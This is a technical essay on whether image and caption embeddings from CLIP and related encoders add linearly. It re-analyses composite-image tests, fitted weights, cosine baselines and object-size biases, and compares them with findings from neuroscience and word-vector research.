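Berasi and colleagues report that their method classifies attribute-object pairs better than the equivalent with plain addition, and conclude that linear structure is insufficient for images. On a score that combines accuracy on seen and unseen pairs, the composed image vectors did better than CLIP's own captions on UT Zappos, a shoe dataset (13.9 against 4.4), but worse on MIT-States (8.6 against 11.1). The composed vectors also used labelled training photographs, which may explain more of the large gain on UT Zappos than addition does.

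When Berasi and colleagues fed composed vectors to an image generator, some of the failures showed that the directions contained more than the intended concepts. "Tiger" plus "horse" produced something close to a zebra, and "dog" plus "forest" something close to a bear. The direction for "boat" also seemed to include water. An average over photographs includes whatever tends to appear with the concept, so the resulting vector may not be the concept's own contribution to the embedding.

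Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, extended the method to DINOv2, treating its space as flat, and to encoders whose embeddings lie on hyperbolic surfaces. They found usable vectors for attributes and objects in all of them. They also found that an unseen pair can be recognised without composing it, by scoring the image against the attribute and the object separately and adding the two scores. In flat space the two procedures are nearly the same, because the dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. Success at classifying unseen pairs therefore shows that each concept can be read from the embedding on its own. An encoder could pass such a test and still place "green house" far from the sum of the vectors for "green" and "house". To check, one can embed the combination itself and compare it with the sum.

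## The test with two images on one canvas

Bhalla and colleagues ran a small test of linearity, checking whether CLIP's embedding of two combined inputs equals the average of the two separate embeddings. They combined two images, $x_a$ and $x_b$, by placing $x_a$ in the top left quarter of a blank image and $x_b$ in the bottom right quarter. They combined two captions by appending one to the other.

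CLIP embeds the two parts and the composite separately, which gives $z_a$, $z_b$ and $z_{ab}$. Bhalla and colleagues then solved

$$w_a z_a + w_b z_b = z_{ab}$$

for the fitted weights $w_a$ and $w_b$. They used OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open reimplementation of CLIP whose embeddings have 512 entries. The equation has to hold for all 512 entries with only two adjustable numbers, so there is almost never an exact solution. The best one can do is find the weights that bring the sum closest to $z_{ab}$. The cosine similarity between the sum and $z_{ab}$ then measures how close it gets.

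The test used photographs from ImageNet, tiny images from CIFAR100, photographs of attribute-object pairs from MIT-States, and captions from COCO. The first part of each combined input is the top left image or the first caption.

| Inputs | Weight of first part | Weight of second part | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.45 ± 0.09 | 0.76 ± 0.05 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.45 ± 0.08 | 0.42 ± 0.08 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
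| MIT-States | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.45 ± 0.09 | 0.76 ± 0.05 |
| COCO captions | 0.59 ± 0.12 | 0.47 ± 0.12 | 0.88 ± 0.04 |

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the joint embedding is approximately the average of the other two, because the weights are close to 0.5. They describe the setting as a toy one and the result as "preliminary evidence" for linearity. That caution is appropriate, especially for images, because weights near 0.5 are compatible with a poor fit and their conclusion does not discuss the cosines. The cosine of 0.76 for images means that the best weighted sum still points about 40 degrees away from the composite's embedding, compared with about 28 degrees for captions.

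The weights also differ slightly by position. In all three image collections, the top left picture's weight is 0.03 higher than the bottom right picture's, and the first caption's weight is 0.12 higher than the second's. If the items were assigned to positions at random, the encoder itself gives some positions more weight than others, unlike a plain average. The paper does not report how many pairs went into each row, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller gap is. It also does not state whether the embeddings had length 1 in this test, which affects the expected weights.

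Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, reused the test before training a sparse autoencoder on MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and their reports. They took 100,000 random pairs of X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and placed each pair in opposite quarters of a blank canvas. The two weights each averaged 0.49, and the average cosine was 0.97, much higher than for CLIP. But the weights varied from pair to pair more than three times as much as CLIP's, with a spread of about 0.32, so weights of 0.2 or 0.8 were not unusual. Renzulli and colleagues note this variability but take the high cosine as support for linearity.

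### Merged words

Fitting the weights separately for each pair makes the test lenient, since the sum only has to match for some choice of weights. An older test on word vectors fixed the weights in advance. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied words with several meanings, such as "tie" (a piece of clothing or a drawn match). Under a simple statistical model of how people produce text, they proved that the vector of such a word is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its meanings would have if each were a separate word, with each meaning weighted by its share of the word's occurrences.

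To test this, they created ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing every occurrence of either word in Wikipedia with a single artificial word. They then trained a vector for each artificial word while keeping the vectors of uninvolved words fixed. If one word of a pair occurs 3,000 times and the other 1,000 times, the predicted vector is 0.75 times the first word's vector plus 0.25 times the second's. With ten pairs, the predicted and trained vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 or 0.91, depending on the training method. With 30,000 pairs, which merged about 90% of the vocabulary, the average fell to between 0.75 and 0.77. Some drop is to be expected, because most of an artificial word's neighbours in the text are then artificial too, and the original vectors no longer describe the meanings well.

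Arora and colleagues then rebuilt ordinary word vectors as sums of at most five directions from a dictionary of about 2,000, much as SpLiCE and sparse autoencoders do with image embeddings. The directions for "tie" included some close to words for clothing, sports results and electrical wiring.

However, their explanation for why word vectors add does not carry over to images. In their model, a word's vector depends on the average of all the contexts where it occurs. Merging two words pools their contexts, so the merged word's average is a weighted average of the original two. An image encoder embeds one picture at a time and has no set of contexts to average.

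### What else changes on the canvas

Placing a picture on the canvas also changes the picture, whereas joining two captions leaves their wording intact. Each picture is half as wide and half as high as when CLIP embeds it alone, and it sits in a corner with blank space beside it. Any of these changes could shift its embedding, and the shift would count as a failure to add. This may be one reason captions scored higher.

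Counting patches shows how large the change is. At its usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, ViT-B/32 cuts an image into 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide. A picture in one quarter of the canvas is 112 pixels wide, or three and a half patches, so it fills only nine whole patches and parts of seven others. Across the canvas, 18 patches are completely blank, and the middle patch contains a corner of each picture.

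Loss of fine detail is probably not the main problem. CIFAR100 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so they lose nothing in a 112-pixel space, yet they scored no better than ImageNet photographs. The unusual layout may matter more. Two unrelated pictures placed diagonally on a blank canvas are probably rare among the captioned web images used to train CLIP. CLIP may also represent the layout itself, as something like "collage" or "white background", which neither picture's own embedding would contain.

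Shrinking and moving the pictures could account for the whole misfit in the ImageNet result, even if embeddings add perfectly. Suppose that two full-size pictures have perpendicular embeddings, and that moving either picture into its quarter changes its embedding to one with a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the original. Suppose also that each change is perpendicular to both original embeddings and to the other change. If the composite's embedding is exactly the average of the two changed embeddings, the best weighted sum of the originals still has a cosine similarity of only 0.76 to it. The ImageNet result is also compatible with the opposite case, in which shrinking and moving a picture has no effect on its embedding and the whole misfit is a failure to add.

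In other respects, the canvas makes addition easier than an ordinary photograph would. The two pictures do not overlap or cast shadows on each other, and blank space separates them. Even a perfect score would not show that CLIP's embedding of a photograph of a dog leaning against a bicycle is the sum of an embedding for the dog and one for the bicycle.

One could separate these effects by embedding each picture alone in its own quarter of an otherwise blank canvas. Call these embeddings $z_a'$ and $z_b'$, and let $z_0$ be the embedding of an empty canvas. The cosine similarity between $z_a$ and $z_a'$ then measures the combined effect of shrinking, moving and blank space on the first picture. Exact addition on the canvas predicts

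$$z_{ab} = z_a' + z_b' - z_0,$$

where the subtraction keeps the blank canvas from counting twice, as in the rectangle of Uselis and colleagues. One would apply this to the embeddings before scaling, or compare directions only. Embedding the shrunken picture in the centre of the canvas as well would separate the effect of size from that of position. For CLIP this control is only a proposal, since neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Renzulli and colleagues included it.

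### Pairs of objects in brains and classifiers

Neuroscientists used this control long before CLIP. In *Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* (2005), Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo recorded from single neurons in a late stage of the monkey visual system. They showed the monkeys one, two or three objects at a time, for a tenth of a second per display. They also showed every object in a pair alone, at the same size and in the same position.

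Zoccolan and colleagues plotted the response to each pair against the sum of the responses to its two objects. If neurons average the two responses, the points fall on a line with a slope of 0.5. The 79 neurons that responded to the objects gave a slope of 0.55. For three objects, the slope was 0.37, compared with the 0.33 that averaging predicts. Individual neurons followed the averaging rule less closely. Among the 34 most selective ones, averaging accounted for a median of 63% of the variation in responses to pairs, after allowing for noise.

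Neurons in the brain don't always average their responses to two objects either. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, studied areas that specialise in faces and bodies. A neuron there can respond to a pair as if only one of the objects were present, or its response can be a weighted average of its responses to each object alone, depending on the objects' categories, positions and contrast.

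Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, ran the analogous test on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. Such a network scans an image with small filters instead of letting all patches exchange information. They presented 49 objects alone at each of three positions, then 200 pairs and 200 triplets of the same objects. In a late layer, the slope was 0.60 for pairs and 0.42 for triplets. These slopes are close to averaging, though not as close as those of the monkey neurons.

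A slope computed over thousands of units can hide large differences between them. In *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023) compared the later layers of five convolutional classifiers with brain scans of people viewing pairs of objects. In about half the layers, the overall slope was similar to that in the human visual cortex. But depending on the layer, only 5% to 35% of the units had individual slopes between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with about 75% of the small volumes of brain tissue that the scanner measured.

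Mocz and colleagues also correlated a layer's whole pattern of responses to a pair with the average of its patterns for the two objects. Of these measures, this is the closest to the cosine in the canvas test. The correlation was above 0.8 in every layer they sampled, and equal weights for the two objects gave the best prediction. In the human data, the average predicted the response to a pair about as well as a repeated measurement of the same pair did. All but one of the network layers fell significantly short of that standard.

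Mocz and colleagues argue that a correlation above 0.8 is unsurprising, because the pair contains the same visual features as the two single objects. They see the shortfall from 1 as evidence that the networks distort an object's representation when another object is present. The same argument applies to the canvas test, where the composite also repeats the content of its parts. Their experiment does make one possible confound in the canvas test, background colour, less worrying, since changing the background from grey to white had little effect. But both backgrounds were blank, so the experiment doesn't show how blank space affects the embedding of a picture that normally fills the frame.

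These results suggest that addition would probably remain imperfect in the canvas test even with the control. The classifiers departed from averaging even though each object had also appeared alone. But they were all convolutional networks trained on category labels, and CLIP's transformer could behave differently.

The control would not deal with another problem, which Jacob and colleagues discovered when they tested VGG-16 with random weights. This untrained network had a slope of exactly 0.5, closer to averaging than the trained network's. Any two photographs produced almost the same activity in it, with an average correlation of 0.98. The responses to object A, to object B and to both together were therefore nearly identical, so the response to the pair had to be about half the sum of the responses to A and B. An encoder that gives similar embeddings to all its inputs can pass the canvas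 test in the same way. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this may explain much of MedCLIP's cosine of 0.97, and why such different weights fitted almost equally well.

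## How to read the fitted weights and the cosine

An encoder that gives nearly the same embedding to every picture can pass the canvas test, so the meaning of a score depends on how similar the embeddings of unrelated pictures are. Some algebra gives the exact relationship and lets us reexamine the published numbers. The recalculated figures below do not appear in the papers. They are rough estimates because they assume that every embedding has length 1 and that the published averages describe one typical pair.

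### Solving for the weights

Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two parts, and let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the composite's cosine similarities to the first and second part. The residual is the difference between the composite's embedding and the weighted sum. With the best weights, it is perpendicular to both parts, since otherwise a small change in one of the weights would shorten it. This gives two equations,

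$$w_a + c\,w_b = s_a, \qquad c\,w_a + w_b = s_b,$$

and their solution is

$$w_a = \frac{s_a - c\,s_b}{1-c^2}, \qquad w_b = \frac{s_b - c\,s_a}{1-c^2}.$$

The subtraction prevents double counting. If the two pictures resemble each other, a composite may be similar to the first partly because it is similar to the second.

The weighted sum, the residual and the composite's embedding form a right-angled triangle whose longest side has length 1. The cosine between the sum and the composite's embedding is therefore just the length of the sum:

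$$\cos = \sqrt{w_a s_a + w_b s_b} = \sqrt{w_a^2 + w_b^2 + 2c\,w_a w_b}.$$

For example, if $c$ is 0.3 and the composite has similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 to its parts, the weights are 0.60 and 0.32 and the cosine is 0.76.

Unless the fit is perfect, the weighted sum is shorter than the embedding it approximates. SpLiCE reconstructions are also shorter than the original embeddings, and the sparsity penalty shortens them further, so Bhalla and colleagues rescale them to length 1.

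The squared cosine is the share of the composite's squared length that the sum accounts for. At a cosine of 0.76, the sum accounts for 58% and leaves 42% unexplained. For the captions, the cosine is 0.88, which leaves 23% unexplained.

### Why weights near 0.5 are not evidence of averaging

When the composite is equally similar to both parts, the two weights are equal, and the formulas reduce to

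$$w = \frac{\cos}{\sqrt{2+2c}}.$$

Once we know the cosine and $c$, the size of the weights tells us nothing more.

Bhalla and colleagues found an average similarity of $c = 0.3$ between COCO photographs. At that similarity, the plain average of two embeddings has length 0.81. To reach length 1, an encoder that averages perfectly would have to multiply both weights by 1.24, raising them from 0.5 to 0.62. With a cosine of 0.76, the formula instead gives weights of 0.47, close to the 0.48 and 0.45 reported for ImageNet. The weights are therefore near 0.5 because the fit is incomplete, and they would be further from 0.5 if CLIP added the two embeddings perfectly.

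This assumes that the test used embeddings of length 1. Without that scaling, the weights could differ, but the best cosine would stay the same because shrinking a part's weight can offset lengthening its embedding.

### The score of an encoder that does not compose

Suppose a composite is no more similar to its own parts than to any other picture. Then $s_a$ and $s_b$ both equal $c$, and the fit gives

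$$w = \frac{c}{1+c}, \qquad \cos = c\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}.$$

| Similarity of unrelated pictures ($c$) | Both weights | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.96 |

A cosine of 0.76 is well above this baseline if the similarity $c$ between unrelated pictures is 0.3, but equal to it if $c$ is 0.7. The same score can therefore be informative for one encoder but not for another. As $c$ approaches 1, the weights approach 0.5 and the cosine approaches 1, so an encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would get a perfect result.

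The baseline exceeds $c$ because adding embeddings dilutes what distinguishes them but not what they have in common. At $c = 0.3$, the sum of two photographs' embeddings has a cosine of 0.37 with any third photograph's embedding. With five photographs, the cosine rises to 0.45, so a test on composites with more parts needs a higher baseline.

We can estimate $c$ for each published test by solving the formula for the cosine backwards:

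$$c = \frac{\cos^2 - w_a^2 - w_b^2}{2\,w_a w_b}.$$

| Inputs | Reported cosine | Implied $c$ | Baseline cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MIT-States | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| COCO captions | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Chest X-rays (MedCLIP) | 0.97 | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.95 to 0.97 |

Rounding and the variation between pairs could shift the first three values of $c$ by about 0.05. The X-ray row gives a range because the weights in that test varied widely. The value for ImageNet is close to the 0.3 that Bhalla and colleagues measured directly on COCO, which suggests that their test did use embeddings of length 1.

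CLIP's results are all clearly above the baseline, so its composites resemble their own parts more than they resemble other pictures. The ImageNet result is stronger than the CIFAR100 result, even though the two look almost identical in the original table. CIFAR100's tiny pictures have embeddings that are more similar to each other, so unrelated pictures would also get much more of the CIFAR100 score.

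The baseline accounts for nearly all of MedCLIP's score. An encoder whose composites had nothing specific in common with their parts would have scored about the same, so we can't tell from this test whether MedCLIP's embeddings compose linearly.

### Where the shared similarity comes from

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined the embeddings of a CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder before the scaling to length 1. The image embeddings form a thin shell, shaped like a stretched sphere, whose centre is well away from zero. On COCO, the mean image embedding is 0.94 times as long as the typical distance between an embedding and that mean. By Pythagoras, two unrelated photographs should then have an average similarity of about

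$$\frac{0.94^2}{1 + 0.94^2} = 0.47.$$

At this value, the baseline cosine is 0.55. Bhalla and colleagues found a value of 0.3 for an OpenCLIP model of the same size, which gives a baseline of 0.37. Even two versions of CLIP may therefore need different baselines on the same photographs.

The offset appears to help CLIP's training. A large batch usually contains several images that fit the same caption, such as two beach scenes, but the training objective treats every pairing except the original one as false. Levi and Gilboa argue that placing common themes near the mean reduces the penalty for these matches, because an embedding near the mean is moderately similar to everything. To test this, they shifted the image embeddings towards zero and away from it, and found that the overall loss was lowest close to their original position.

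The baseline therefore also depends on which pictures a test uses. Levi and Gilboa define a picture's "conformity" as its average cosine similarity to the others in a collection. Ordinary scenes have higher conformity than pictures of distinctive people or objects. A composite of two ordinary street scenes will therefore get a higher score than a composite of two unusual pictures, even if the encoder adds both equally well.

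Conformity takes little compute to estimate because it is almost perfectly correlated (0.9998) with a picture's cosine similarity to the mean embedding. For vectors of length 1, a picture's average similarity to all pictures exactly equals its similarity to their mean times the length of that mean. Conformity differs only in leaving out the comparison of a picture with itself. Levi and Gilboa report a slope of 1.461 for images, but the mean of vectors of length 1 cannot be longer than 1, so this is probably the slope of the reverse relation. The length of the mean would then be the reciprocal, 0.68, and its square is 0.47, the same average similarity as before.

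*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) reports that CLIP's embeddings are much less concentrated around a common direction than those of text-generating language models, and attributes the difference to CLIP's projection layer and contrastive training. So a cosine that would be good evidence of additivity in CLIP could be unremarkable in one of those language models.

### Subtracting the mean

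The simplest remedy is to subtract the shared mean direction before fitting. Composites probably have a mean of their own because of the canvas layout, so it is better to subtract a separate mean from each group and fit

$$z_{ab} - \mu_{\text{composites}} \approx w_a\,(z_a - \mu_{\text{parts}}) + w_b\,(z_b - \mu_{\text{parts}}).$$

The centred embeddings of unrelated pictures have an average similarity of about zero, so the baseline is also about zero.

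We can estimate how CLIP would have scored. If a composite contains the shared direction as strongly as a single picture does, subtracting the mean lowers every dot product by $c$. When the composite has the same similarity $s$ to both parts, the centred cosine becomes

$$\sqrt{2}\;\frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

For ImageNet, $s$ is about 0.62, and centring lowers the cosine from 0.76 to about 0.61. The centred cosine falls to 0.44 for CIFAR100, but only to 0.80 for captions. On ImageNet, the sum leaves about 63% of the variance unexplained, compared with 42% of the squared length. The squared-length figure is lower because it includes the direction that all photographs share. Still, two unrelated centred embeddings in 512 dimensions would rarely have a cosine close to 0.61.

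Centring could in principle also remove something meaningful. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by using SpLiCE to decompose the mean COCO image embedding into words. They got terms such as "flickr", "posed" and "closeup", which describe photographs in general rather than the content of any particular one. The mean of a narrower collection contains more specific content. For chest X-rays, it would contain whatever represents a chest X-ray, so the centred test would measure only whether the differences between patients add. That is more relevant to a sparse autoencoder meant to find signs of disease.

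The mean matters for theory too. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that an ideal embedding of two objects has to be a sum of the embeddings of each. Their argument looks for the vector that is as similar as possible to the two objects in the picture and as dissimilar as possible to all others. This gives the direction

$$2x_1 + 2x_2 - \sum_j x_j,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the embeddings of the two objects and the sum runs over all objects. Kang and colleagues drop the last term because random directions in a high-dimensional space roughly cancel. With a shared mean, they do not. For 100 objects with an average similarity of 0.3, the last term has a length of about 55, compared with about 3 for the rest. The best vector would then point almost directly away from the shared direction, which is nothing like the sum of the two objects. The argument works for centred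 embeddings, where the last term really is zero.

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) account for the shared direction when they try to isolate an object by averaging its embeddings over many random backgrounds. The differences between backgrounds average out, but the mean background remains because photograph embeddings occupy only a narrow cone of the space.

Centring removes only what is constant across a group of embeddings. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied six encoders and found that image and text embeddings remained well separated after being shifted to a common mean. Part of the gap came from features that respond only to images or only to text, such as one for badly cropped pictures, and whose strength varies from input to input. Similarly, a feature for "two unrelated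 pictures in one frame" might respond more strongly to some composites than to others, in which case subtracting the composites' mean would remove only its average effect.

### Fitting the wrong parts

A second remedy is to measure the baseline directly by fitting the composite's embedding with the embeddings of pictures that are not in it, then comparing the resulting cosine with the cosine for the true parts. This requires no assumption about the shape of the space. Replacing only one of the two parts at a time also shows how much each contributes.

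The ImageNet averages allow a prediction of what such a test would find, if replacement pictures are as similar to the composite as unrelated pictures are to each other:

| Pictures used in the fit | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated pictures | 0.41 |
| One true part alone | 0.62 |
| One true part and one unrelated picture | 0.64 |
| Both true parts | 0.76 |

The cosine's rise from 0.64 to 0.76 is the evidence that the embedding contains something specific to the second picture. A cosine of 0.76 alone does not show this, because one true part is enough to reach 0.64.

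The choice of replacement pictures determines what the comparison measures. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) describes CLIP's embeddings as unevenly spread and concludes that cosine similarity alone does not fully capture how inputs are related. The embeddings of two dog photographs are likely to share a good deal beyond the mean of all photographs, and subtracting that mean would not remove it. If a composite contains a terrier and a bicycle, random replacements test whether the sum captures anything about the two pictures, while a different terrier and a different bicycle test whether it captures more than their categories. Success on the first test may be enough for an autoencoder with features like "dog".

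### What the sum leaves out

CLIP always gives the same image the same embedding, so the residual isn't random like measurement error. It can still be noise in the sense that it depends on irrelevant details, such as exactly where a picture's edge falls relative to the patches. One could test this by building each composite several times, shifting the pictures by a few pixels each time. The part of the residual that changes between versions is noise in this sense, and the rest is systematic.

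The systematic part can be divided further by averaging the residuals over many different pairs. The average is the part common to all composites, which presumably reflects the canvas. The rest is stable but specific to each pair, and could come from shrinking and moving the pictures or from an interaction between them. If a linear classifier trained on these residuals can predict something about the composite that one trained on the sum cannot, the residual carries information.

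There is already evidence of such information, from rendered scenes rather than composite images. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) modelled CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes as a sum of one vector per object. On one dataset, the sums achieved an R² of 0.75. Giving each object a separate vector for each of its two places in the scene raised this to 0.84. The gain of 0.09 is more than a third of the variance that the first model left unexplained. However, an untrained encoder also gained 0.06, so part of CLIP's gain may come from having more vectors to fit or from positional effects that do not depend on training.

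Attributes provide another example. Adding separate vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere gives the same sum for a red cube and a blue sphere as for a blue cube and a red sphere. Yet *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear classifiers can read the attributes of particular objects from CLIP's image embeddings. Their accuracy was about 0.9 with two objects and about 0.6 in crowded scenes, which is well above chance. The embeddings must therefore contain information about which colour belongs to which shape that a sum of attribute vectors leaves out. This result is compatible with a sum of whole-object vectors, since "red cube" can have its own vector.

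### Unequal weights

Additivity does not require equal weights, but very unequal ones can make a high cosine meaningless. If the composite's embedding were identical to the first picture's, the fit would give weights of 1 and 0 and a perfect cosine, even though the second picture contributed nothing. If half of all composites had the same embedding as their first picture and the other half had the same embedding as their second, both weights would average 0.5. Only their standard deviation, also 0.5, would show that each composite's embedding matched just one of its pictures.

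The spread of 0.09 in CLIP's ImageNet result rules out this extreme. MedCLIP's 0.32 is harder to interpret, because similar parts make the weights unstable. Subtracting one weight formula from the other gives

$$w_a - w_b = \frac{s_a - s_b}{1-c}.$$

Suppose a composite is more similar to one part than to the other by 0.01. At $c = 0.3$, the weights differ by 0.014, but at $c = 0.95$ they differ by 0.2. MedCLIP's widely varying weights may therefore reflect tiny differences in similarity rather than one X-ray dominating the other.

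Where unequal weights are real, object size may be one cause. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) rendered about 190,000 images of two to five everyday objects, controlling how large each object appeared. They compared each image's embedding with embeddings of single objects and recorded which object was the closest match. In images with one large and three small objects, the large one was the closest match in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. If all four objects were equally likely to match, the figure would be 25%. On COCO photographs, the corresponding figure was 37% to 44%.

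These percentages measure how often an object is the closest match, not its weight in the embedding. If perpendicular object embeddings had weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the first object would be the closest match every time. A small but consistent difference in weight can therefore produce a large gap in the percentages.

Abbasi and colleagues suggest that large objects dominate because they cover more patches. In CLIP's vision transformer, a summary vector gathers information from all the patches and becomes the embedding. In 8,000 images with one large and two small objects, this vector gave more attention to the large object. Attention weights don't establish where the final embedding's content comes from, but the explanation is plausible and compatible with additivity. If one object covers four times the area of another and the weights are proportional to area, the sum has weights of 0.91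 and 0.23 at $c = 0.3$, and the cosine can still be 1. A sparse autoencoder could represent such an embedding as one strong and one weak feature, but the weak one might be lost in the fitting error.

Both pictures in the canvas test fill a quarter of the frame, so size cannot explain unequal weights, but salience could, at least for individual pairs. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) argues that CLIP's image encoder concentrates on the most salient object and encodes the surroundings as its context. In one example, the map of regions that CLIP responds to for "motorcycle" is strong but includes the rider as part of the machine, while the map for "person" barely picks out the rider. The paper suggests that focusing on the salient object works well for matching images with web captions, which rarely list everything in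 view. We cannot judge from a handful of such maps how common the problem is.

Differences in the lengths of the original embeddings could also make the weights unequal. Suppose an encoder adds two embeddings of lengths 8 and 12 before scaling. The weights on the scaled embeddings then have a ratio of 2 to 3, even though the encoder treated both equally. Levi and Gilboa found that these lengths do vary, and that the longest embeddings in COCO belong to unusual captions, such as one whose writer was not sure what the image showed. Fitting the unscaled embeddings as well would show whether length explains the unequal weights.

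When two captions were joined, the first had the larger weight, and Abbasi and colleagues found a similar pattern in lists of objects. For captions naming four objects, the closest single-object caption was the first object's in 44% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Most CLIP text encoders let each word draw only on the words before it, but a version without this restriction also favoured the first object. Two sentence encoders trained only on text slightly favoured the last.

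Abbasi and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in CLIP's training on image-text pairs. Captions usually mentioned the largest object early in a sample of 200,000 pairs from LAION, the web collection used to train many versions of CLIP. They propose that the image encoder is biased towards large objects, and that the text encoder becomes biased towards early words as it learns to match the image encoder. Consistent with this, the bias towards the first object grew between 2 and 10 billion training examples. This evidence is circumstantial because nobody trained a model on captions with the order shuffled.

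The bias can affect CLIP's answers. Abbasi and colleagues asked models to choose between a correct caption and one in which an absent object replaced a real one. OpenAI's CLIP was right 99.6% of the time when the wrong caption began with the absent object and the correct caption began with the largest object. When those objects came last in their captions, it was right 52.2% of the time, little better than guessing. In a weighted sum, replacing an object that has a small weight barely changes the embedding, so the two captions are hard to tell apart.

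A small weight doesn't mean the information is gone, however. For captions with two objects, linear classifiers trained on the text embeddings of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 identified the first object 97% of the time and the second 85%. With three objects, they did worse on the middle one (46%) than on the last (63%), so an object's contribution does not simply shrink with each position. Caption length may also play a part, since joining two captions produces a longer text than either. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* found that the similarity between a caption and a fixed image of random noise depends on the caption's length.

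To separate these causes in composite images, one can swap the two pictures and fit the weights again. If the larger weight stays with the top left corner, the encoder gives that position more influence. If it moves with the picture, the cause is a property of the picture, such as its salience or the length of its embedding.

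## Objects pasted on backgrounds, compared across encoders

Zaazou and Thomas made 300,000 composites by pasting objects from COCO onto backgrounds from Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They used these to compare encoders, including DINOv2, that were trained in several ways. Most photographs show an object in front of a background, so the composites resemble them more closely than two pictures in opposite corners of a canvas do.

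Their score is the cosine similarity between the composite's embedding and the plain sum of its parts' embeddings, all scaled to length 1:

$$S = \cos(z_{ab},\; z_a + z_b).$$

Here $a$ is the object and $b$ is the background. This test weights them equally in every composite, whereas the canvas test fits the weights. Fitting the weights here could only raise the score.

| Encoder | What it learned from | ViT-B | ViT-L | ConvNeXt |
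|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | captions, plus image-only tasks | 0.91 | 0.90 | – |
| CLIP | captions | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet-21K classifier | about 21,000 category labels | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| MAE | filling in hidden patches | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-1K classifier | 1,000 category labels | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 0.66 | 0.64 | – |

ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers of two sizes, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. The two transformers score almost the same, but ConvNeXt scores lower with every training method, with the largest drop for the ImageNet-21K classifier. The encoders trained with captions score highest in every column. SigLIP 2's result shows that an encoder can score high when its training includes image-only tasks. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that caption-trained encoders combine objects and backgrounds almost linearly.

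### Additivity or a shared direction

The ranking could also reflect how similar each encoder's embeddings are to one another. If composites were no more similar to their own parts than to other pictures, unrelated pictures would need an average similarity of about 0.88 to produce a score of 0.91, about 0.77 to produce CLIP's 0.82, and about 0.59 to produce DINOv2's 0.66. Zaazou and Thomas do not report these similarities for images, and they did not test centred embeddings or mismatched parts. Measurements on related models give a partial indication of the similarities.

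Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, measured the length of the mean embedding, whose square is the average similarity. On COCO photographs, the length was 0.691 for CLIP and 0.702 for the original SigLIP, giving average similarities of 0.48 and 0.49. The SigLIP figure is a reasonable substitute for SigLIP 2, because Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, found that similarities between ImageNet photographs have almost the same distribution in both models. These average similarities give baseline scores of only 0.56 and 0.57, so a shared direction probably does not account for the whole of either encoder's score.

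How far the scores exceed the baseline depends on the pictures. For a dataset of indoor scenes, measurements by Restrepo and colleagues imply an average similarity of 0.74 for CLIP. The baseline would then be 0.80, almost as high as CLIP's actual score. Places365 is much more varied, but we would need its average similarity to be sure that its baseline is lower.

For DINOv2, the nearest available figure comes from *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), which grouped the model's activations into clusters and found an average cosine similarity of 0.30 between the cluster centres. Individual image embeddings are probably less similar to each other than the centres are, because averaging within a cluster removes much of what distinguishes its members.

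From these figures we can estimate the scores after subtracting the shared mean, using the same formula as for the canvas test. CLIP has a second row that uses the lower similarity Bhalla and colleagues measured. DINOv2 has a second row for the extreme case of no shared similarity.

| Encoder | Score | Assumed average similarity | Baseline | Estimated centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
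| CLIP | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| CLIP | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

SigLIP 2 still scores highest. Even if its average similarity were 0.6, its centred score would be about 0.76, which is above both estimates for CLIP. CLIP probably still scores higher than DINOv2, but their scores would be equal if CLIP's average similarity were 0.48 and DINOv2's were 0.1.

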